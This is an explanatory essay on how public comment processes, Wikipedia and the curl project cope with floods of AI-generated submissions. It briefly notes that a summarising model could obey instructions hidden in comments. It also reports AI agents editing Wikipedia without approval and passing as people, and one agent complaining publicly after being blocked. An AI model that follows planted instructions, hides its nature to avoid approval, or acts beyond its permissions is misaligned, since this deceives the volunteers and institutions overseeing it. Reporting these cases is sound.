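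Agencies can avoid much of this problem by considering the reasons people give and ignoring how many people give them. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US law doesn't require agencies to consider the number of comments. Pai said the FCC already worked this way in 2017. If so, this remedy would not have changed the decision, but announcing the policy clearly beforehand might have persuaded the industry not to spend its $4.2 million.

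Considering only the reasons in comments, and not how many people sent them, works best when an agency needs information, such as whether a new heater will fit in a small apartment. But an elected board also has good reason to ask how many of its constituents object to paying for one. Considering only reasons favors people who can afford lawyers, though chatbots may reduce that advantage.

AI can also flood an agency with objections, and the agency has to respond to those that raise significant issues. A model could write 500 technical objections in an afternoon, some citing studies that don't exist. If an official needed an hour to check each one, checking them all would take three months of work. A limit on submissions per person, like Wikipedia's limits on how quickly editors can act, would help only if the agency could tell contributors apart.

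### Summaries written by AI

An agency can also use AI to read the comments. Today's models could have reduced the 22 million comments from 2017 to a list of arguments that officials could read in a day. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted policy feedback, cites a smaller project from 2024 in which the US Office of Head Start, which runs preschool programs, used language models to analyse comments on a proposed rule.

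An AI summary can let officials take in the main arguments again, but residents have to trust the model to represent their comments. The model could leave out an unusual point, or follow instructions hidden in a comment, as some shopping agents did. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules agencies made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

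Officials can check a summary by reading a random sample of the comments. If the summary has missed an argument that appears in 1% of comments, a sample of 500 has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including it. The check won't find a crucial fact that only one person mentioned. The model would need to pass unusual comments like that to an official instead of summarising them.

### Choosing participants at random

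Organisers of a citizens' assembly invite people at random instead of relying on whoever decides to write in. They choose a group, often about 100, that resembles the population in age, sex, region and other characteristics. Members hear evidence, discuss it over several days and make recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

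A randomly selected assembly on net neutrality would have made the 18 million fake comments irrelevant, and the student would have had the same chance of an invitation as anyone else. The FCC would have needed to draw names from a list of residents, though, because about 80 of every 100 names drawn from the comments would have been fake.

A random sample of 100 people measures opinion only to within about 10 percentage points. Many people also decline the invitation, so those who accept may be unusually interested in politics even if their ages and regions match the population. Organisers can influence the result by choosing the experts and questions.

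If an assembly replaced open comments, the biggest loss would be information. An assembly drawn from the whole United States would probably not include the engineer with the traffic measurements. It would also exclude almost everyone outside it from the decision. An agency could instead keep open comments to collect evidence, and ask an assembly what the public would think after considering it. US agencies would generally need a change in the law to abolish open comments.

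### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people deliberate without adding to what officials have to read. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities tested a system they named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his work on public debate. It helps a small group, usually five people, write a statement they can all support:

1. Each person writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
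2. A language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the system combines those rankings to select the most promising drafts.
3. The group members rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a criticism of the winning one.
4. The language model uses the criticisms to write new versions, and the members choose again.

The system waits for everyone to finish before it moves on, so writing faster gives no advantage. Each person contributes one opinion and one criticism, so no one can win by writing more.

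The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. In one, a participant in each group acted as mediator and wrote a statement to compete with the AI's. People preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Agreement within groups also rose by about 8 percentage points on average. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms rather than simply repeating the majority's view. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

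A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not trained professionals. The members wrote to the system instead of talking to one another, so they had little chance to question an opponent or hear why the issue mattered to that person. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false claim. It could also agree on a statement vague enough to avoid the real disagreement.

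A public body that used the system would still need to decide whom to invite. In a group of five, one person with a false identity would supply a fifth of the opinions. If anyone could join, a campaign could fill whole groups.

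## Wikipedia and open-source projects: rate limits and approval for bots

Wikipedia and many open-source software projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, accept work from strangers and settle disputes by discussion. Unpaid volunteers do much of the checking, whereas government agencies pay officials to read public comments. Software can now produce an edit or a bug report faster than a volunteer can check it, and this matters more here than how quickly people react.

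### How Wikipedia admits bots

On Wikipedia, a bot is a program that makes changes without a person deciding on each one. Bots undo vandalism, archive old discussions and rename categories. Wikipedia's bot policy sets high standards for them because they can edit far faster than people, get less scrutiny per edit and can cause severe disruption when they go wrong.

Anyone who wants to run a bot on the English Wikipedia has to describe its task in a public request. Applicants should be editors in good standing with experience of that kind of work. Other editors comment, and the Bot Approvals Group, a group of technically skilled volunteers, usually arranges a short trial before deciding. Approval covers only the task in the request, so the community keeps control over what people automate. Without this process, a programmer who preferred British spelling could change thousands of articles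 overnight, and anyone who disagreed would have to argue for changing them back.

Each bot has its own account, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, so other editors can see when a program made an edit. By default, Wikipedia leaves approved bots' edits out of its list of recent changes. Volunteers who check that list for vandalism can then focus on edits by people.

A bot shouldn't normally make more than 20 edits a minute without explicit permission, and bots doing non-urgent work should go slower than those undoing vandalism. The limit protects both the servers and the reviewers, but it is still far above human speed. If a volunteer needs 30 seconds to check an edit, it takes ten volunteers to keep up with one bot at this limit.

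Trials do more than rate limits to contain a faulty new bot, because they cap its total edits even when everyone is asleep. In a 2008 discussion in *Bot policy/Archive 23*, from Wikipedia's bot policy talk page, an editor complained of finding one morning that a malfunctioning bot had made nearly 1,000 edits in two hours. That is about eight a minute, well within today's norm. The editor suggested a limit of five a minute for a bot's first 1,000 edits, which would still have allowed 600 in the same time. Someone replied that trials typically ended after 50 or 100 edits.

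A bot's operator has to repair any damage the bot does and make sure someone answers questions about it. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot that misbehaves or lacks approval. The burden of a mistake therefore falls mainly on the operator rather than on the volunteers who find it.

The policy also divides the work between bots and people. Bots generally can't correct spelling without supervision, because a program may not be able to tell a mistake from a deliberate misspelling, such as one in a quotation. Undoing vandalism can be an exception if editors agree to tolerate a certain error rate.

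A newcomer who edits by hand needs no approval. The bot rules burden people who automate their editing, if other editors can identify them.

### AI agents that edit at human speed

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting, and created several of its own. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated, and the account replied that it was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. One editor posted a string of characters designed to trigger Claude's safety features, which silenced the agent, and another blocked the account.

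A blocked account can usually still write on its own discussion page. Days later the agent used this page to post a long complaint about the editors' conduct, and the editors then removed that access too. The agent also wrote a blog post about its treatment, although its operator told reporters that he "might have suggested" the post, according to Gizmodo.

TomWikiAssist edited about as fast and as much as a person, so a limit on editing speed would not have caught it. The bot policy still applied in principle, because any program that edits articles needs approval, however slowly it works. But editors had to recognise the agent by its prose before they could apply the policy. On 19 March, they reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which connected through home internet addresses and ignored warnings. An agent that passes as a person avoids the approval process, the label and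 the speed limit.

The next day, the English Wikipedia adopted a broader rule. Its earlier guideline had barred only the use of AI to write new articles from scratch, as Adair (2026) explains in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. The new one also prohibits AI-generated text in existing articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that editors "were being overwhelmed" by problems involving language models. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz.

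The German Wikipedia had passed a stricter ban in February, covering discussion pages as well as articles. The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* reports a vote of 208 to 108, so about a third of the voters opposed it. Extending the ban to discussion pages makes sense for a community that decides by talking, because an agent can reply to every objection at length and at any hour, and volunteers who run out of time may stop answering.

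English Wikipedia editors may still use AI to polish their own writing, if it adds no content, and to translate articles from a language they know well enough to check the result. These exceptions help people who write English as a second language. Quartz reports that the guidelines also caution reviewers against acting on writing style alone, since some people naturally write like a language model. Newcomers are probably more likely to be wrongly suspected of using AI than regular editors, who can point to years of earlier work.

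In June, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales ruled out letting AI edit articles directly. He said newer models invent fewer facts but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, announced that it had found unapproved edits by AI agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that none of the edits were on pages that general readers would see. The foundation also said heavy traffic from the agents may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Responsible operators avoid this by slowing their bots when the servers are busy.

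### The curl bug bounty

Open-source projects receive bug reports as well as changes, and someone has to check whether each report is true. curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and billions of people use it indirectly through other software. In April 2019 the project began paying bounties for reports of security flaws, roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the bounties led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and totaled more than $100,000.

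Language models made it easy to write a convincing vulnerability report without finding a vulnerability. One such report in Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) described a function that doesn't exist and a crash that never happened. By July 2025, this "AI slop" made up about a fifth of submissions. Other reports had also got worse, and Stenberg suspected that AI had misled some of the people who sent them.

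The curl team could dismiss obvious nonsense in minutes, but a plausible false report could take far longer. Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for at least 30 minutes, and sometimes up to three hours, per person, or at least 1.5 hours of work in total. At that minimum, the team spent about ten hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports were valid (1.5 / 0.15), and 30 hours when 5% were. Eight reports arrived in one week that July, and some of the seven team members might have had only three hours a week for curl.

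The curl project stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. It also left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports, and moved to the reporting system on GitHub, where it keeps its code. Reports became less frequent at first, though some slop still arrived, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) explains that GitHub's system was not good enough and that curl returned to HackerOne in March, without the bounty.

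After that, most of the false reports disappeared, but the total number of reports kept growing. The table combines Stenberg's posts about the bounty, his *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), his newsletters of 11 April and 24 October 2026, and daily.dev's summary of *High-Quality Chaos*.

| Period | Security reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2024 | 1–2 a week | 15% |
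| 2025 | 2 a week, later 3–4 | Under 5% |
| April 2026 | About 7 a week | 15–16% |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | – |

Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were guessing for money, but it probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. When Stenberg polled developers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, they described the same change, which suggests that the AI tools had improved. Money doesn't fully explain the earlier flood of reports either. According to HackerOne, reports to other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed mostly flat while curl's rose sharply.

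### When the reports are right

Some AI-assisted work has been extremely useful. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). Aisle also sent a separate list of 160 ordinary bugs, most of which curl's developers considered genuine, and one of its engineers became the fourth most frequent contributor of changes to curl in 2026 (both figures are from Stenberg's newsletter of 25 September 2026). Anthropic also found a high-severity flaw.

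This makes the volume of reports harder to manage, because the team can't ignore them. By October, every recent vulnerability report had involved AI to some extent. Stenberg argues in *ignore the slop* (2026) that refusing to read such reports would leave real flaws in place and betray curl's users. Attackers with the same tools could find those flaws too.

Accurate reports also take longer to assess. In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. According to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three weren't bugs. The fix proposed in the remaining report would have introduced the vulnerability it described. A person still had to establish that many of the bugs were unlikely ever to affect anyone.

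Stenberg's slides include a calculation of this imbalance in dollars by Contrast Security, a software security company. An AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review the findings, at 30 minutes each, would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes.

In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), Stenberg wrote that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his working hours. By October, all the key maintainers felt overloaded, according to Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). The project still made at least 166 bug fixes in 23 days in September, but his newsletter of 14 November 2026 describes a struggle to make room for new development.

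The curl team has responded partly by setting its own pace. It stopped working on pending reports for a few days before the October release, and Stenberg spread the 45 findings over several days to lighten the load. None of Aisle's 160 bugs was a vulnerability, so the developers decided to fix whichever ones they wanted, in any order and without a deadline. This is like collecting orders for a batch auction, except that the slower side chooses when to process them.

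Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly. More volunteers can then help assess them, but attackers get slightly more time to exploit a flaw before most users have the fix. Stenberg accepts this risk for less serious flaws, which made up over 90% of recent submissions.

### What the remedies cost a newcomer

AI-written changes to curl's code increased as well. About 200 automated checks run on each proposed change before anyone reviews it, and in January Stenberg thought these would keep low-quality work away from the reviewers. In October, the project limited every contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

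This limit ties a contributor's speed to the reviewers'. If a proposal takes a week to review, nobody can get more than two reviewed per week, even with an agent that writes one every five minutes. The limit doesn't affect a newcomer with a single fix, and nobody has to work out who used AI. But productive regulars may have to wait even when their work is good.

All of these remedies affect honest newcomers differently from someone who can open many accounts for free.

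| Remedy | Cost to a new human contributor | Effect on someone with many accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on open proposals | Very little | Each account gets its own allowance |
| Approval for bots | None if they work by hand | Little if the bots pass as people |
| Disclosure of AI use | A sentence, and perhaps some suspicion | Little if they lie |
| Reputation scores | They start without a record | They replace an account with a bad record |
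| Deposit | Money up front, which they may lose | They pay for every report |
| No reward | They work for nothing | Every account becomes less profitable |
| Closing to newcomers | They can't take part | New accounts are useless |

Someone with 50 accounts could have 100 proposals open under curl's limit of two per account. New accounts also weaken punishments. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation when a project rejects a report as invalid, but Stenberg notes that a new user can create another account the following week. An identity check, like those proposed for ticket lotteries, would give each person a single allowance and make a bad reputation harder to escape, but it would turn away people who want to contribute anonymously.

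A deposit would work without an identity check, as in a lottery for appointments. Suppose curl still paid $500 for a minor vulnerability and kept a $30 deposit whenever it rejected a report. Someone with a 5% chance of being right would lose $3.50 per report on average (0.05 × $500 − 0.95 × $30). A more careful researcher with a 15% chance would still gain $49.50. But without a bounty, the careful researcher would lose an average of $25.50 per report.

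Stenberg rejected a fee because he considered it hostile for a project that aims to be open to everyone, and because international payments and refunds would create extra work. He preferred to stop paying bounties, though he recognised that some skilled professionals might leave. Ending bounties costs a hobbyist less than a deposit would, and it requires no money up front from people in poorer countries.

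Disclosure takes little effort, but it is useful only if reviewers can act on it. On Wikipedia, a bot label lets volunteers filter out routine edits. At curl, where AI plays some part in every recent security report, a label would not help reviewers decide what to read first. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* instead asks people to explain the problem briefly "in your own human voice" and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. This saves reviewers time without excluding anyone for using AI, but it is harder on people who rely on AI to write in English.

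Closing a project to newcomers would protect reviewers most reliably, but it would also shut out people who find real problems. By late 2024, curl had paid 69 bounties to 27 people. Five regulars earned 44 of them. The other 25, more than a third, went to 22 people who had each earned only one or two, and the regulars had also started as newcomers.
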